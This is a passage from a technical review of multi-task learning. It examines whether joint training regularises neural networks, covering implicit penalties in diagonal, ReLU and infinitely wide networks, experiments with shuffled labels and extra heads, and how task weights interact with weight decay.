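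Li and colleagues also explain why the multi-task case is hard. The standard way to find an implicit penalty is to rewrite training as mirror descent, a method with a known penalty. They proved that this is impossible in general for their network, because the coefficients in a group share a parameter. Tasks in a joint network share parameters too. The effect is also not wholly implicit, because someone has to choose when to stop training.

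Classification gives a stronger result. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, approaches zero only as the network's outputs grow without limit. Lippl and Lindsey cite a theorem that covers both diagonal and ReLU networks trained on this loss. As training continues, the direction of the parameters approaches one that meets the first-order conditions for the smallest parameter norm at a given margin (how clearly the network separates the right answer from the wrong ones). For joint diagonal networks, a small parameter norm means a small $\ell_{1,2}$ norm. This penalty is entirely implicit, because training uses no weight decay. But the theorem applies only in the limit of infinite training, and meeting the first-order conditions does not guarantee that the norm is the smallest possible.

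### ReLU networks and unrelated tasks

Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak (2024), in *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions*, found that the same kind of penalty can change a task's solution even when the other tasks are unrelated. They studied networks with one shared hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Neuron $i$ has input weights $w_i$ and a vector $v_i$ of output weights, one for each task. Every task uses the same training inputs but has its own labels.

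Scaling $w_i$ up and $v_i$ down by the same factor leaves a ReLU network's predictions unchanged, so the argument for diagonal networks applies again. Minimising the sum of squared weights is equivalent to fixing the length of every $w_i$ at 1 and minimising

$$\sum_i\lVert v_i\rVert_2=\sum_i\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k v_{ki}^2}\,.$$

Nakhleh and colleagues compare this penalty to the multi-task lasso, which selects a common set of features for several regressions. Unlike an ordinary lasso, which chooses from a fixed list, joint training also learns the features themselves.

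With a single input variable, each neuron adds a kink to the fitted function, and its output weight for a task is the change in that task's slope at the kink. For one task, the penalty is the sum of the absolute changes in slope, and many functions can share the lowest penalty. For example, training points at $x=0,1,2,3$ with labels $0,0,1,3$ can be joined by straight lines with slopes of 0, 1 and 2. The slope rises by 1 at $x=1$ and again at $x=2$, so the penalty is 2. A function that stays flat until $x=1.5$ and then rises with slope 2 also passes through all four points. Its slope changes once, by 2, so its penalty is also 2, and weight decay does not favour either function.

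Now add a second task with labels $0,0,-1,-1$. Its slope falls by 1 at $x=1$ and rises by 1 at $x=2$. If both tasks connect their points with straight lines, they share two kinks. Each kink adds $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}$ to the penalty, for a total of about 2.83. If the first task instead has a single kink at $x=1.5$ and the second keeps its two, the total is $1+2+1=4$. The penalty now favours the straight-line solution, although the second task moves in the opposite direction to the first.

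Nakhleh and colleagues prove that, with one input variable and two or more tasks, connecting the dots is always an optimal solution. It is the only one unless the vectors of slope changes at two neighbouring points have exactly the same direction, which has probability zero when the labels are drawn from any continuous distribution. To illustrate the theorem, they trained networks on five points, using three random initialisations. The single-task networks learned three different functions. When the researchers added a second task with random labels, all three networks connected the dots.

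Random labels contain no information about the first task, so information transfer cannot explain the change. This makes it a cleaner case of regularisation than the discount in Lippl and Lindsey's simulations, and may explain why Caruana's pure-noise outputs sometimes helped. Test error may not fall, however, because the function still passes through every training point, including any with a wrong label, and the penalty only affects its shape between them. Nakhleh and colleagues suggest that connecting the dots may be preferable, because the function stays closer to the data between points and should be more robust to small changes to the input.

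With more input variables, they analysed what happens when there are many tasks. Suppose a hundred other tasks each give a neuron an output weight of 1. Together they contribute a norm of 10, which puts a further task in the last row of the table above. Its own weight now carries an almost exactly quadratic penalty. In general, if $c_i$ is the norm of the other tasks' weights on neuron $i$, the cost to one task of a weight $v$ is approximately

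$$\sqrt{c_i^2+v^2}-c_i\;\approx\;\frac{v^2}{2c_i}.$$

For that task, training amounts to a regression on a fixed set of neurons with a weighted $\ell_2$ penalty. Such regressions are kernel methods, and their solutions vary much less than those of single-task ReLU networks. In an experiment with eight training points in two dimensions, Nakhleh and colleagues added 100 tasks with coin-flip labels. The fitted surfaces for the original task became nearly identical across runs and often much smoother.

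Adding tasks therefore changes the kind of regularisation. Training on a single task favours solutions that use few neurons. With many tasks, joint training favours small weights for each task, spread over the shared neurons. If the right solution depends on only a few of those neurons, the single-task $\ell_1$ penalty would suit it better. Lippl and Lindsey's ReLU simulations are consistent with this, since joint training did not help when the main task needed only a subset of the auxiliary task's features.

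Their simulations also show that the benefit of joint training depends on how closely the two tasks' features match. When the features were similar but not identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9, joint training beat single-task training only when main-task examples were scarce. A slightly different feature needs its own neuron, and the penalty is lower only for neurons that both tasks use.

In these ReLU results, the explicit penalty on squared weights implicitly couples the tasks. The same weight decay applied to separate networks would give each task its own $\ell_1$ penalty. The coupling supports Caruana's expectation that weight decay promotes sharing, at least for networks with one hidden layer, but it could be weak in a joint network trained without weight decay. Nakhleh and colleagues characterise the best possible solutions and leave open whether gradient descent always finds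 them, although it did in their small experiments.

### Very wide networks

A wide enough linear encoder has room for every task's single-task solution. An extremely wide network also contains these separate solutions, but Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2021) proved in *How Infinitely Wide Neural Networks Can Benefit from Multi-task Learning* that it can still benefit from joint training with weight decay. When sharing between tasks reduces the weight-decay penalty, the separate solutions no longer have the lowest penalty.

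Under one strict definition, joint training has no effect on a model if deleting all the other tasks' data never changes what it learns for a given task. Such a model cannot benefit from multi-task learning. Several well-known theories of infinitely wide networks describe models of this kind. In those theories, the hidden features hardly change during training, so each head fits its own task on a fixed set of random features.

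Heiss and colleagues instead let weight decay act on all the layers while training adjusts all of them. For ReLU networks, they derived the penalty on functions that remains as the width goes to infinity. With one hidden layer, one input variable and no penalty on the biases, it behaves essentially like

$$\int\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k f_k''(x)^2}\;dx ,$$

where $f_k''(x)$ measures how sharply task $k$'s function bends at $x$. This is the continuous version of adding up kinks. If one task's function bends sharply at some point, the others can bend there cheaply. With several input variables, the penalty does the same for directions in the input space, so a task finds it cheaper to vary in directions that already matter to other tasks.

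Joint training differs from separate training only because of the square root in the penalty. The earlier working paper *Infinite width (finite depth) neural networks benefit from multi-task learning* (2021) compares this network with one whose first layer stays at its random starting values. The penalty then contains $\sum_k f_k''(x)^2$ without the root. A sum of squares splits into one term per task, so joint training gives exactly the same functions as separate training. In the example of two tasks with a coefficient of 1 each, squaring gives $1+1=2$ whether or not they share an input, so sharing no longer lowers the penalty. Joint training can therefore regularise in this way only if the encoder learns its features.

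Nakhleh and colleagues' comparison with kernel methods does not conflict with this. In their networks, all the tasks help determine the features, which can be treated as fixed only when considering one task among many.

The coupling also depends on the exact form of weight decay. Heiss and colleagues point out that the coupling disappears in networks with one hidden layer under a slightly different parameter penalty, which Parhi and Nowak had studied. Adding layers strengthens the coupling, because the tasks then share whole functions in the earlier layers as well as individual neurons.

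As in the finite networks, weight decay is the explicit part of the regularisation and the link between the tasks is the implicit part. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best solution. The working paper briefly suggests that gradient descent without weight decay could produce a similar effect, provided the initial weights are not scaled in the way that keeps the features fixed.

### Separating ridge from information

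The most detailed account of how joint training changes test error concerns a simpler model, in which the tasks share no parameters at all. Alrashdi, Dhifallah and Sifaou (2026), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Multi–Task Learning*, analysed $T$ linear tasks, each with its own parameter vector $w_t$. Training minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[L_t(w_t)+\frac{\gamma_1}{2}\lVert w_t\rVert^2+\frac{\gamma_2}{2}\lVert w_t-\bar w\rVert^2\right],$$

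where $\bar w$ is the average of the $T$ vectors. The $\gamma_1$ term is an ordinary ridge penalty, the linear-model version of weight decay. The $\gamma_2$ term pulls the tasks towards their average, and setting it to zero gives separate training. This is soft parameter sharing, so the coupling between the tasks is explicit. Alrashdi and colleagues call its effect implicit regularisation because the objective turns out to be equivalent to a different one that nobody wrote down.

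They assume that the labels of task $t$ come from a true vector $\xi_t=v_0+\sigma v_t$, where $v_0$ is common to all tasks and $v_t$ belongs to one. Both are random vectors of length 1. The measure of similarity is

$$\rho=\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

Random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so $\rho$ is also the cosine similarity between any two tasks' true vectors. Identical tasks have $\sigma=0$ and $\rho=1$. $\rho$ is 0.5 when the common and individual parts are equally large, and approaches zero as the individual part grows. The learner observes only $k$ of the inputs, so even a perfect fit to the training data leaves the effect of the other inputs unexplained.

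When the numbers of inputs and examples are large and there are many tasks with equally large training sets, joint training has the same test error as training each task separately with the penalty

$$\frac{\gamma_1+\gamma_2}{2}\lVert w_t\rVert^2-\frac{\gamma_2R(\rho)}{2}\left(\bar\xi_t^{\top}w_t\right)^2 .$$

Here $\bar\xi_t$ is the observed part of the task's own true vector, scaled to length 1. The factor $R(\rho)$ rises from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for identical ones. Nobody could train with this penalty, because it depends on the true vector that training is meant to find, but it shows what the coupling does.

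The coupling term pulls each $w_t$ towards the average $\bar w$. If the tasks are unrelated, their vectors point in all directions and $\bar w$ is close to zero, so the pull shrinks $w_t$ and acts as an extra ridge penalty of strength $\gamma_2$. If the tasks are similar, their errors cancel in the average but their common direction remains, so the pull is partly towards the true direction. At $R=1$ the two $\gamma_2$ terms in the expanded coupling term cancel along the true direction, and the extra shrinkage affects only the parts of $w_t$ that point elsewhere.

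This separates two explanations that are usually conflated. The extra ridge penalty is ordinary regularisation, which a single-task baseline can also have by raising $\gamma_1$ to $\gamma_1+\gamma_2$. The second term is information from the other tasks. In the plotted classification setting, $R(\rho)$ was always larger than $\rho$, so moderately similar tasks helped more through this term than their similarity alone would suggest.

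Alrashdi and colleagues also plotted the test error against the number of observed inputs per training example, $\kappa=k/n$. As a model gains parameters, its test error often falls, climbs to a peak around the size at which it can only just interpolate the training data, and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. In linear regression with separate training, the peak is at $\kappa=1$, where there are as many parameters as examples. Coupling moves the peak to a higher $\kappa$. In a simulation with three tasks of 400 examples each and a similarity of 0.8, it moved smoothly from $\kappa=1$ towards $\kappa=3$ as $\gamma_2$ increased. Very strong coupling makes the three vectors nearly equal, so in effect one vector has to fit all 1,200 examples, and it needs 1,200 parameters to do so.

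In that simulation, with two classification tasks and a logistic loss, separate training had its peak at $\kappa\approx0.41$. Weak coupling lowered the peak, but strong coupling raised it again and moved it to twice that value. When many tasks were coupled, the test error fell steadily as $\kappa$ increased. About 80 tasks were enough to reach the limit that the theory describes.

The advantage also depends on how similar the tasks are. In a simulation with four tasks, the error of the first task fell as the tasks became more similar, but separate training gave a lower error when similarity was low. Alrashdi and colleagues set $\gamma_2$ to ten times $\gamma_1$ in this case. When tasks are unrelated, the coupling adds little except shrinkage, and this setting probably produced too much shrinkage.

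Their comparisons switch off the coupling but keep $\gamma_1$ fixed, at values as low as 0.0001. The separately trained models therefore lose the extra ridge penalty along with the information from the other tasks. A stronger ridge penalty alone should also lower a double-descent peak, because it stops the parameters from growing large to fit the last few training examples. The curves show that coupling similar tasks helps a weakly regularised model, but a baseline with a well-chosen $\gamma_1$ might recover part of the gain.

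## Experiments on whether joint training itself reduces overfitting

An extra task can help a network by constraining it, by giving it more information, or both. Either effect narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so the better experiments keep the extra outputs but remove the information in them. When Caruana did this, the benefit of joint training disappeared. In a later experiment, training on a single task with several heads and no new labels gave as large a benefit as adding real extra tasks.

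### A narrower gap

Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *High-Modality Multimodal Transformer*, trained a network called HighMMT on four tasks with very different inputs: detecting humour and sentiment in videos of people speaking, making predictions about hospital patients from tables and time series, and recognising digits from images and sound. Over 60 passes through the training data, the joint and single-task networks learned at about the same rate, but the joint network had a smaller gap between training and validation accuracy. The similar rate matters because slower learning also makes the gap smaller for a while.

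Despite the smaller gap, one network shared by all four tasks had a lower average accuracy (68.7 per cent) than four separate networks (70.2 per cent). Liang and colleagues got their best results by training one shared network, then splitting its shared layers into several copies, each for a group of similar inputs, and training further.

| | Humour | Sentiment | Patients | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
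| Examples in the dataset | 16,514 | 22,777 | 36,212 | 70,000 |
| Separate networks | 63.7 | 79.4 | 67.7 | 70.4 |
| One fully shared network | 63.1 | 79.2 | 63.7 | 68.6 |
| Groups chosen at random | 62.9 | 79.5 | 67.6 | 70.4 |
| Groups of similar inputs | 66.2 | 80.2 | 68.2 | 71.1 |
| The same groups, without shared training first | 61.2 | 78.5 | 64.8 | 71.1 |

The last two rows differ only in the initial shared training, which added 5 points on humour, the smallest dataset, and nothing on digits, the largest. Liang and colleagues attribute this pattern to overfitting on the smaller datasets, which is plausible. But tasks with few examples also benefit most from the information in other tasks' data, so the same pattern would appear if the gain came from that information rather than from reduced overfitting.

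### Extra outputs without information

Caruana listed several uninteresting reasons why extra outputs might help. Their gradients could act as noise, which sometimes improves generalisation by itself. The extra outputs could also raise the effective learning rate of the shared layer relative to the heads, or use up capacity. To test these possibilities together, he shuffled the extra labels among the training examples. In the driving problem, the target position of the lane markings in each road image now came from another image chosen at random. This kept the number of outputs and the distribution of their labels the same.

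Joint training had helped with the proper labels. In the driving problem, the steering error was 0.058, against 0.069 for the best of four sizes of single-task network. In a second problem, which used images from a robot's camera, the error in locating a doorknob fell from 0.081 to 0.062. The pneumonia network made 6 to 12 per cent fewer errors, depending on the fraction of patients it had to classify as low-risk. Shuffling the labels brought performance back to about the single-task level in all three problems, although Caruana gives no figures for this.

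Shuffled labels still take up capacity, so the test can't rule out that joint training helped by leaving less capacity for the main task. Caruana therefore compared joint networks with single-task networks of many sizes. He also trained joint networks larger than all the single-task networks combined, and they still did better.

This is good evidence that information explains the gains in Caruana's problems, but weaker evidence that extra outputs never regularise. In the driving problem, for example, he used early stopping for both the single-task and multi-task networks, so the single-task baseline already had some protection against overfitting. A small additional regularising effect from the extra outputs could easily have gone unnoticed.

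Early stopping may also explain why random labels had no effect here but changed the solution in the ReLU experiments of Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak. Their networks trained until they fitted the random labels. A network stopped early has hardly begun to fit the shuffled labels, so it has learned few features for them that the main task could reuse.

An extra task that looks unrelated can still carry information useful to the main task, so it is a poor substitute for shuffling the extra task's labels. *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors* describes a network that learns a function of $A+B$ from binary codes for $A$ and $B$. Adding a function of $A-B$ as a second output lowered the average test error from 0.0648 to 0.0631 over 50 trials, a small but statistically significant gain. The two functions are uncorrelated, and supplying the second one as an extra input made no difference. As an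 output, it helps the network learn to decode $A$ and $B$, which both tasks require. Shuffling removes this information because it breaks the link between the extra labels and the inputs.

### Fitting random labels

Ruder's claim that joint training lowers Rademacher complexity suggests a different test, which is to randomise the main task's labels and see how well the network can still fit them. Søgaard and Goldberg (2016), in *Deep multi-task learning with low level tasks supervised at lower layers*, did this for chunking (dividing a sentence into short phrases), with labelling each word's part of speech as the extra task. They attached the extra task's head to either the top or the bottom layer of a three-layer recurrent network.

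| Network | Fit to random chunk labels (guessing = 1) | Test score with real chunk labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking alone | 1.298 | 95.28 |
| Part of speech at the top layer | 1.034 | 95.30 |
| Part of speech at the bottom layer | 0.990 | 95.56 |

Søgaard and Goldberg conclude that the extra task acts as a regulariser. With joint training, the fit to random labels fell almost exactly to the level of guessing, which is about 4.5 per cent with 22 possible labels. But even the single-task network fitted only 5.9 per cent of them. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* reports image networks that fit random labels perfectly. The chunking networks were nowhere near that point, so the test probably measured how quickly they began to memorise, not how much they could memorise. Joint training also used one task chosen at random at each step, so if all the networks trained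 for the same number of steps, the joint ones had only about half as many updates on the random labels.

Changes in the network's ability to fit noise also didn't match changes in its chunking score. Adding the extra task at the top layer removed most of the network's ability to fit noise but improved the chunking score by only 0.02 points. Moving the extra task to the bottom layer barely changed the fit to noise but added another 0.26 points. This further improvement probably didn't come from a further loss of capacity to memorise.

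*Learning what to share between loosely related tasks* (Ruder, Bingel and colleagues, 2017) provides a counterexample with the same pair of tasks. In its sluice networks, each task has its own layers, and training determines how much each layer takes from the other task. These networks fit noise easily, yet they reached an average chunking accuracy of 93.48 per cent on text from the same source as their training data, compared with 92.52 for single-task networks and 92.35 for ordinary hard sharing. On text from other sources, such as weblogs for a network trained on newswire, the figures were 86.15, 84.80 and 84.97, in the same order. A joint network can therefore generalise better without losing the ability to memorise. Some of the gain may come from the more flexible architecture, or from a penalty added to keep shared and task-specific features apart.

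### Several heads on one task

Another way to exclude information from other tasks is to use the same labels twice. Caruana did something close to this with the pneumonia network. Alongside the ranking output, he added a second output trained on the same survival records with squared error. The error rate fell by a further 11 per cent for the tenth of patients at lowest risk, but rose by about 2 per cent for the lower-risk half. Squared error works best among low-risk patients, so the benefit probably came from combining two losses with different strengths rather than from regularisation.

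Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2018), in *Pseudo-task Augmentation*, also kept the loss the same. They gave one task several linear heads, each with different random starting weights, and trained the encoder on the average of the heads' losses. The encoder has to produce features that let every head predict the right answer. They proved that the combined gradient from several heads can differ from any gradient a single head could produce. Averaging the heads' predictions before calculating the loss would remove this difference, because an average of linear heads is another linear head. In one version, they froze all but one of the heads at their starting weights, which constrains the encoder more strongly because the frozen heads cannot adapt to it.

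They tested the method on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Recognising the characters of one alphabet is one task, with about ten training images per character. The test errors, in per cent, were:

| | A separate network for each alphabet | One network for all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One head per alphabet | 35.49 | 29.02 |
| Ten heads per alphabet, nine of them frozen | 28.48 | 23.36 |

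Adding nine frozen heads reduced the error by 7.0 points, slightly more than adding 49 real tasks did. The extra heads bring no new images or labels, so this gain can't come from information transfer. All the networks also used dropout at a rate of 0.5, so the gain was in addition to fairly strong explicit regularisation.

Most of the benefit of the real tasks came from something that extra heads don't provide, probably information about how people draw characters. If the other alphabets had worked in the same way as extra heads, they should have added little to a network that already had ten, but they reduced its error by another 5.1 points, about four fifths of the reduction they had achieved with one head.

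The Omniglot results do not establish that the extra heads reduced overfitting, because Meyerson and Miikkulainen report no training errors and the changed gradients might also have helped optimisation. A second experiment, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, allows a comparison with ordinary regularisation. The baseline had an accuracy of 82.75 per cent, and tuning its dropout rate raised this to 83.14. Frozen heads gave 83.30, and the best variant, which repeatedly copied and perturbed the most successful head, gave 83.51. The gain from tuning dropout was therefore 50 to 70 per cent as large as the gains from the extra heads, roughly what one would expect if the heads worked partly as a regulariser.

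Two further results fit this reading. In the version with neither freezing nor copying, increasing the number of heads from four to ten slightly lowered accuracy on the reviews, perhaps because too many heads constrain the encoder too much. On a dataset of about 200,000 photographs of faces, ten heads per task reduced a joint network's error only from 8.14 to 8.10 per cent. Regularisation should matter less with so much data, although the network's encoder had also already been trained on other images.

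### Extra tasks and weight decay

Arithmetic tasks are a more extreme test, because small networks can memorise them completely without learning the rule. Long after memorising the training data, such a network sometimes starts to answer unseen questions correctly, which is called grokking. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 97, and then on those two tasks plus $x^2+y^2$. Half of the possible questions served as training data.

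Without weight decay, neither the two-task nor the three-task networks ever generalised, even in runs of up to 250,000 steps. Joint training was therefore no substitute for explicit regularisation. With weight decay, all the networks generalised eventually:

| Weight decay | Steps until addition generalises: two tasks | Three tasks | Directions needed: two tasks | Three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
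| 1.0 | 13,300 | 21,100 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 16,300 | 26,300 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.3 | 28,500 | 54,500 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| 0.2 | 45,200 | 82,200 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 179,900 | 8.3 | 6.0 |

Averaged over three runs, stronger weight decay made the networks generalise sooner, but adding a third task made them take 1.6 to 1.9 times as long to generalise on addition. If the third task had acted like additional weight decay, the networks should have generalised sooner.

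The last two columns better support the idea that tasks constrain each other. Xu recorded the parameters throughout training and found the main directions in which they moved. He then counted how many of these directions he needed to rebuild a network that answered at least 90 per cent of test questions correctly on every task. Three-task networks needed fewer directions than two-task networks in four of the five settings. Xu suggests that the additional task concentrates the solution into a smaller space.

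A solution that lies along few directions may still be complex. When Xu kept only the 64 largest of the 128 components of the change in each weight matrix, a network that had been almost perfect on two tasks did no better than guessing. The number of directions describes the path of training, and its relation to overfitting is unclear.

Xu also reports that three-task training is more fragile. He tested this by removing part of each gradient that lay outside the main directions. When he removed 10 per cent, neither the two-task nor the three-task networks generalised within the available steps. When he removed half, the two-task network recovered and generalised late, but the three-task networks did not recover. The result was reversed at 5 per cent, which delayed the two-task network by 163 per cent and the three-task network by only 43 per cent. With one run at each level, this is weak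 evidence that a third task makes training more fragile.

### When joint training hurts

Joint training can lower test accuracy by restraining a network too much or by making it overfit more. Too much restraint also lowers training accuracy, so the gap between training and test accuracy stays narrow, whereas more overfitting widens it. Only increased overfitting counts against the claim that joint training regularises. For example, Caruana observed that one overfitting task can make the others overfit too.

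Several of the cases where joint training did worse look more like too much regularisation. Caruana trained a network to predict what a robot would sense after moving 1, 2, 4 or 8 metres. Joint training reduced the error by 11 per cent at 8 metres but increased it by 3 per cent at 1 metre, the easiest task, although the increase was not statistically significant. A task that a network can already learn well has little to gain from regularisation. In the chunking experiments of Ruder and colleagues, hard sharing did worse than single-task training on five of seven kinds of text, and better on the two with the fewest words of training data. This pattern is suggestive at best, because hard sharing also did worse, by half a point, on the kind with the third-fewest words.

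HighMMT gives a better indication. Full sharing lowered accuracy by 4.0 points on the patient data and 1.8 on digits, but by almost nothing on humour and sentiment. The first two tasks have the largest datasets, as one would expect if sharing constrained the network too much. They also have the most unusual inputs, so they may have been poorly matched with the other tasks. Networks with randomly chosen groups mainly give the tasks more parameters, regardless of which inputs are similar, yet they brought both tasks back to within 0.1 points of separate training. A shortage of capacity therefore probably caused most of the loss. Only grouping similar inputs raised accuracy above that of separate networks, which suggests that the gains depended on information the tasks had in common.

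The lack of gains from some other tasks also suggests that joint training helps by providing information rather than by generally restraining memorisation. Søgaard and Goldberg tried recognising names, classifying word meanings and identifying multi-word expressions as additional tasks, and none of them improved results. They conclude that joint training works only when tasks are sufficiently similar. A general restraint on memorising should help even when tasks are dissimilar, unless the dissimilar tasks restrained the network too much.

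Tasks can also interfere with each other for reasons that have little to do with how much they restrain the network. Liang and colleagues reversed the labels of one task at a time and measured the effect on the others. Reversing the humour labels lowered digit accuracy by 57.7 points, while corrupting the digit labels lowered humour accuracy by only 3.5. Reversed humour labels require the same features as correct ones and are no harder to learn, since the head only has to change the sign of its output. The humour task therefore restrained the network about as much as before. Training on the reversed labels probably changed the shared encoder in ways that the digit head could not use. When Liang and colleagues trained only the later layers, which combine the different kinds of input, digit accuracy fell by 8.2 points instead of 57.7.

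## What task weights can change about overfitting

A balancing algorithm changes only the weights on a fixed set of tasks, so it can reduce overfitting only if those weights affect overfitting. Task weights can change the effective strength of weight decay and how much one task's data influence another task's predictions. But in a network that fits all its training data, task weights make little difference unless an explicit penalty such as weight decay is strong or training stops early.

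### Weights and weight decay

Suppose first that two tasks share no parameters and that each network has weight decay of strength $\lambda$. If task $k$ has weight $c$, training minimises

$$c\,L_k(\theta_k)+\lambda\lVert\theta_k\rVert^2\;=\;c\left[L_k(\theta_k)+\frac{\lambda}{c}\lVert\theta_k\rVert^2\right].$$

When each task has its own parameters and weight decay, multiplying a task's loss by $c$ has the same effect on the minimum as dividing its weight decay by $c$. Raising the task weight from 1 to 10 is equivalent to lowering the weight decay from 0.001 to 0.0001, which leaves the task freer to overfit. An algorithm that adjusts these task weights therefore only tunes weight decay separately for each task. Without weight decay, the task weights don't change the minimum.

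The heads of a joint network are separate parameters too, so the same holds for each head once the encoder is fixed. A weight's effect on the path to the minimum depends on the optimiser. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues, 2023) shows that under plain stochastic gradient descent, a task weight acts as a learning rate for that task. Adam cancels a constant weight $\alpha$ in the heads, but the weight still determines the task's share of the combined gradient in the encoder. Weights that change during training cancel only partly even in the heads, because Adam rescales each step using running averages of gradients from steps with different weights.

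With Adam, the direct effect of a constant task weight $\alpha$ on that task's head depends on how the optimiser applies weight decay. If the gradient of the penalty is added to the gradient of the loss before Adam rescales them, the weight's only direct effect on the head is to divide the penalty by $\alpha$. If the optimiser applies weight decay as a separate step, as AdamW does, the weight has no direct effect on the head. Two papers that use the same balancing algorithm may therefore regularise their heads differently. The optimiser can also change which algorithm performs best. With one network on Cityscapes, Elich and colleagues found that uncertainty weighting came first under Adam, while CAGrad, a gradient-balancing algorithm, came first under stochastic gradient descent with momentum.

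### Bias and variance

When tasks share parameters, a weight also controls how much one task borrows from another. The effect is easiest to see with a single shared parameter. Suppose task 1 is to estimate a mean from 5 samples, and task 2 has 50 samples from a source whose mean is 0.3 higher. The noise variance is 1 in both. Training one number $\theta$ on the two average squared errors, with weight $a$ on task 1 and $1-a$ on task 2, gives $\theta=a\bar x_1+(1-a)\bar x_2$, where $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$ are the sample averages. The expected squared error for task 1 is

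$$\underbrace{\frac{a^2}{5}+\frac{(1-a)^2}{50}}_{\text{variance}}\;+\;\underbrace{(1-a)^2\,(0.3)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} .$$

Less weight on task 1 reduces the variance, because the estimate relies more on the larger sample, but it increases the bias.

| Weight on task 1 ($a$) | Variance | Squared bias | Expected squared error | Test loss minus training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (task 1 alone) | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
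| 0.5 (equal weights) | 0.055 | 0.023 | 0.078 | 0.200 |
| 0.355 (best for task 1) | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.071 | 0.142 |
| 0.091 (proportional to samples) | 0.018 | 0.074 | 0.093 | 0.036 |
| 0 (task 2 alone) | 0.020 | 0.090 | 0.110 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from joint training, not from the choice of weight. Equal weights reduce the error from 0.200 to 0.078, and the best possible weight reduces it by only another 0.007. The gap between training and test loss, shown in the last column, can be misleading. It equals $0.4a$, so it keeps shrinking as the weight on task 1 falls, even after the error has started to rise again.

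The best weight for task 1, $a=0.355$, gives task 2 an error of 0.045, compared with 0.020 when task 2 trains alone and 0.078 with equal weights. Task 2's error is lowest at $a=0.065$, where it is 0.019. Reporting an average over tasks therefore means choosing a compromise between the two.

For a noise variance $\sigma^2$, sample sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, and a difference $\delta$ between the true means, the best weight for task 1 is

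$$a^*=\frac{\sigma^2/n_2+\delta^2}{\sigma^2/n_1+\sigma^2/n_2+\delta^2}.$$

If the means are equal, weights proportional to the sample sizes are best. If the means differ by 1 instead of 0.3, the best weight on task 1 is 0.84. Training losses can't show which case applies, because task 1's training loss is lowest at $a=1$ whatever the true difference. Comparing the two sample averages would not help much either, since the standard error of their difference is 0.47, larger than the true difference of 0.3.

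Pulling task 1's estimate towards task 2's average looks like shrinkage, and in that sense it regularises. But weight decay pulls towards zero, and could do as well here only if task 1's true mean lay within about 0.33 of zero. Task 2 adds information by providing a better point to shrink towards, and the task weight controls how much of that information is used.

Chen, Crammer and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted Training for Cross-Task Learning*, studied the same trade-off for networks that learn an encoder from several source tasks to help a target task with little data. They point out that the popular choices, uniform weights and weights proportional to sample size, don't depend on how close each source is to the target. All but one of the terms in their bound on the target's error shrink with more data. The remaining term is the extra loss on the target from using the best encoder for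 the weighted source tasks instead of the target's own best encoder. It corresponds to the 0.3 in the example, and a good choice of weights can make it small.

Their algorithm raises the weight of sources whose gradients in the encoder resemble the target's. It improved performance by an average of 3.1 points on four language tasks with limited target data. The bound covers a version that trains the encoder only on the source tasks. The algorithm can also train the encoder on the target's data, while still choosing weights that lower the target's training loss. This is riskier, because in the example of the two means the same criterion would always put all the weight on task 1 and lose the benefit of task 2.

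### When the network fits every task

In the example, no single number fits both samples, so the weights determine the compromise between them. A large network may not need to compromise. If some setting of the parameters gives every task zero training loss, the weighted sum with any positive weights is zero at exactly those settings, so the set of solutions is the same whichever positive weights are chosen. Weights can still affect which of these solutions training reaches, how close it is to a solution when it stops, or how the losses balance against an explicit penalty. Very weak weight decay doesn't restore their influence, because the norm it minimises doesn't include the task weights, whether it is an ordinary norm or the $\ell_{1,2}$ norm of a joint diagonal network.

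The experiments on this question mostly concern weights on classes or examples within one task. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with 5,000 of each, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data no clear relationship remained. Networks with different weights agreed on individual test images about as often (82 per cent) as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78 per cent), though the 82 per cent figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which should raise agreement. A later replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025),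 also found that the effect fades.

When Byrd and Lipton gave 5 per cent of the training images the wrong label, the network could still fit every image and the weights still made little difference, so no weighting protected it from memorising wrong labels. When they added explicit regularisation, weight decay restored some of the effect of the weights, but dropout did not. They suggest that weight decay matters because it stops the parameters from growing without limit under cross-entropy. Dropout doesn't penalise large parameters. If they are right, weight decay and dropout are not interchangeable in an experiment on balancing algorithms, because only weight decay interacts with the task weights.

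Removing examples of one class did change the predictions. Removal differs from weighting because it changes which solutions fit the data. Translation systems usually set task weights by drawing one task's examples more often, which removes no examples and so should behave like weighting.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that weights lose their effect in linear models with more parameters than examples. With squared error, gradient descent from a given starting point can reach only one exact fit, whatever the weights. The proof allows weights that change at every step, as a balancing algorithm's do, provided each settles at a positive value. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a corresponding explanation for classification with cross-entropy, based on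 the margin between classes.

Zhai and colleagues also showed that, in very wide networks trained with squared error, weight decay gives the weights a lasting effect only when it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. If the regularised network's training loss ends below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of the unweighted, unregularised network by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. In a small test on six digit images, weighted and unweighted training reached the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1 but different ones with a penalty of 10.

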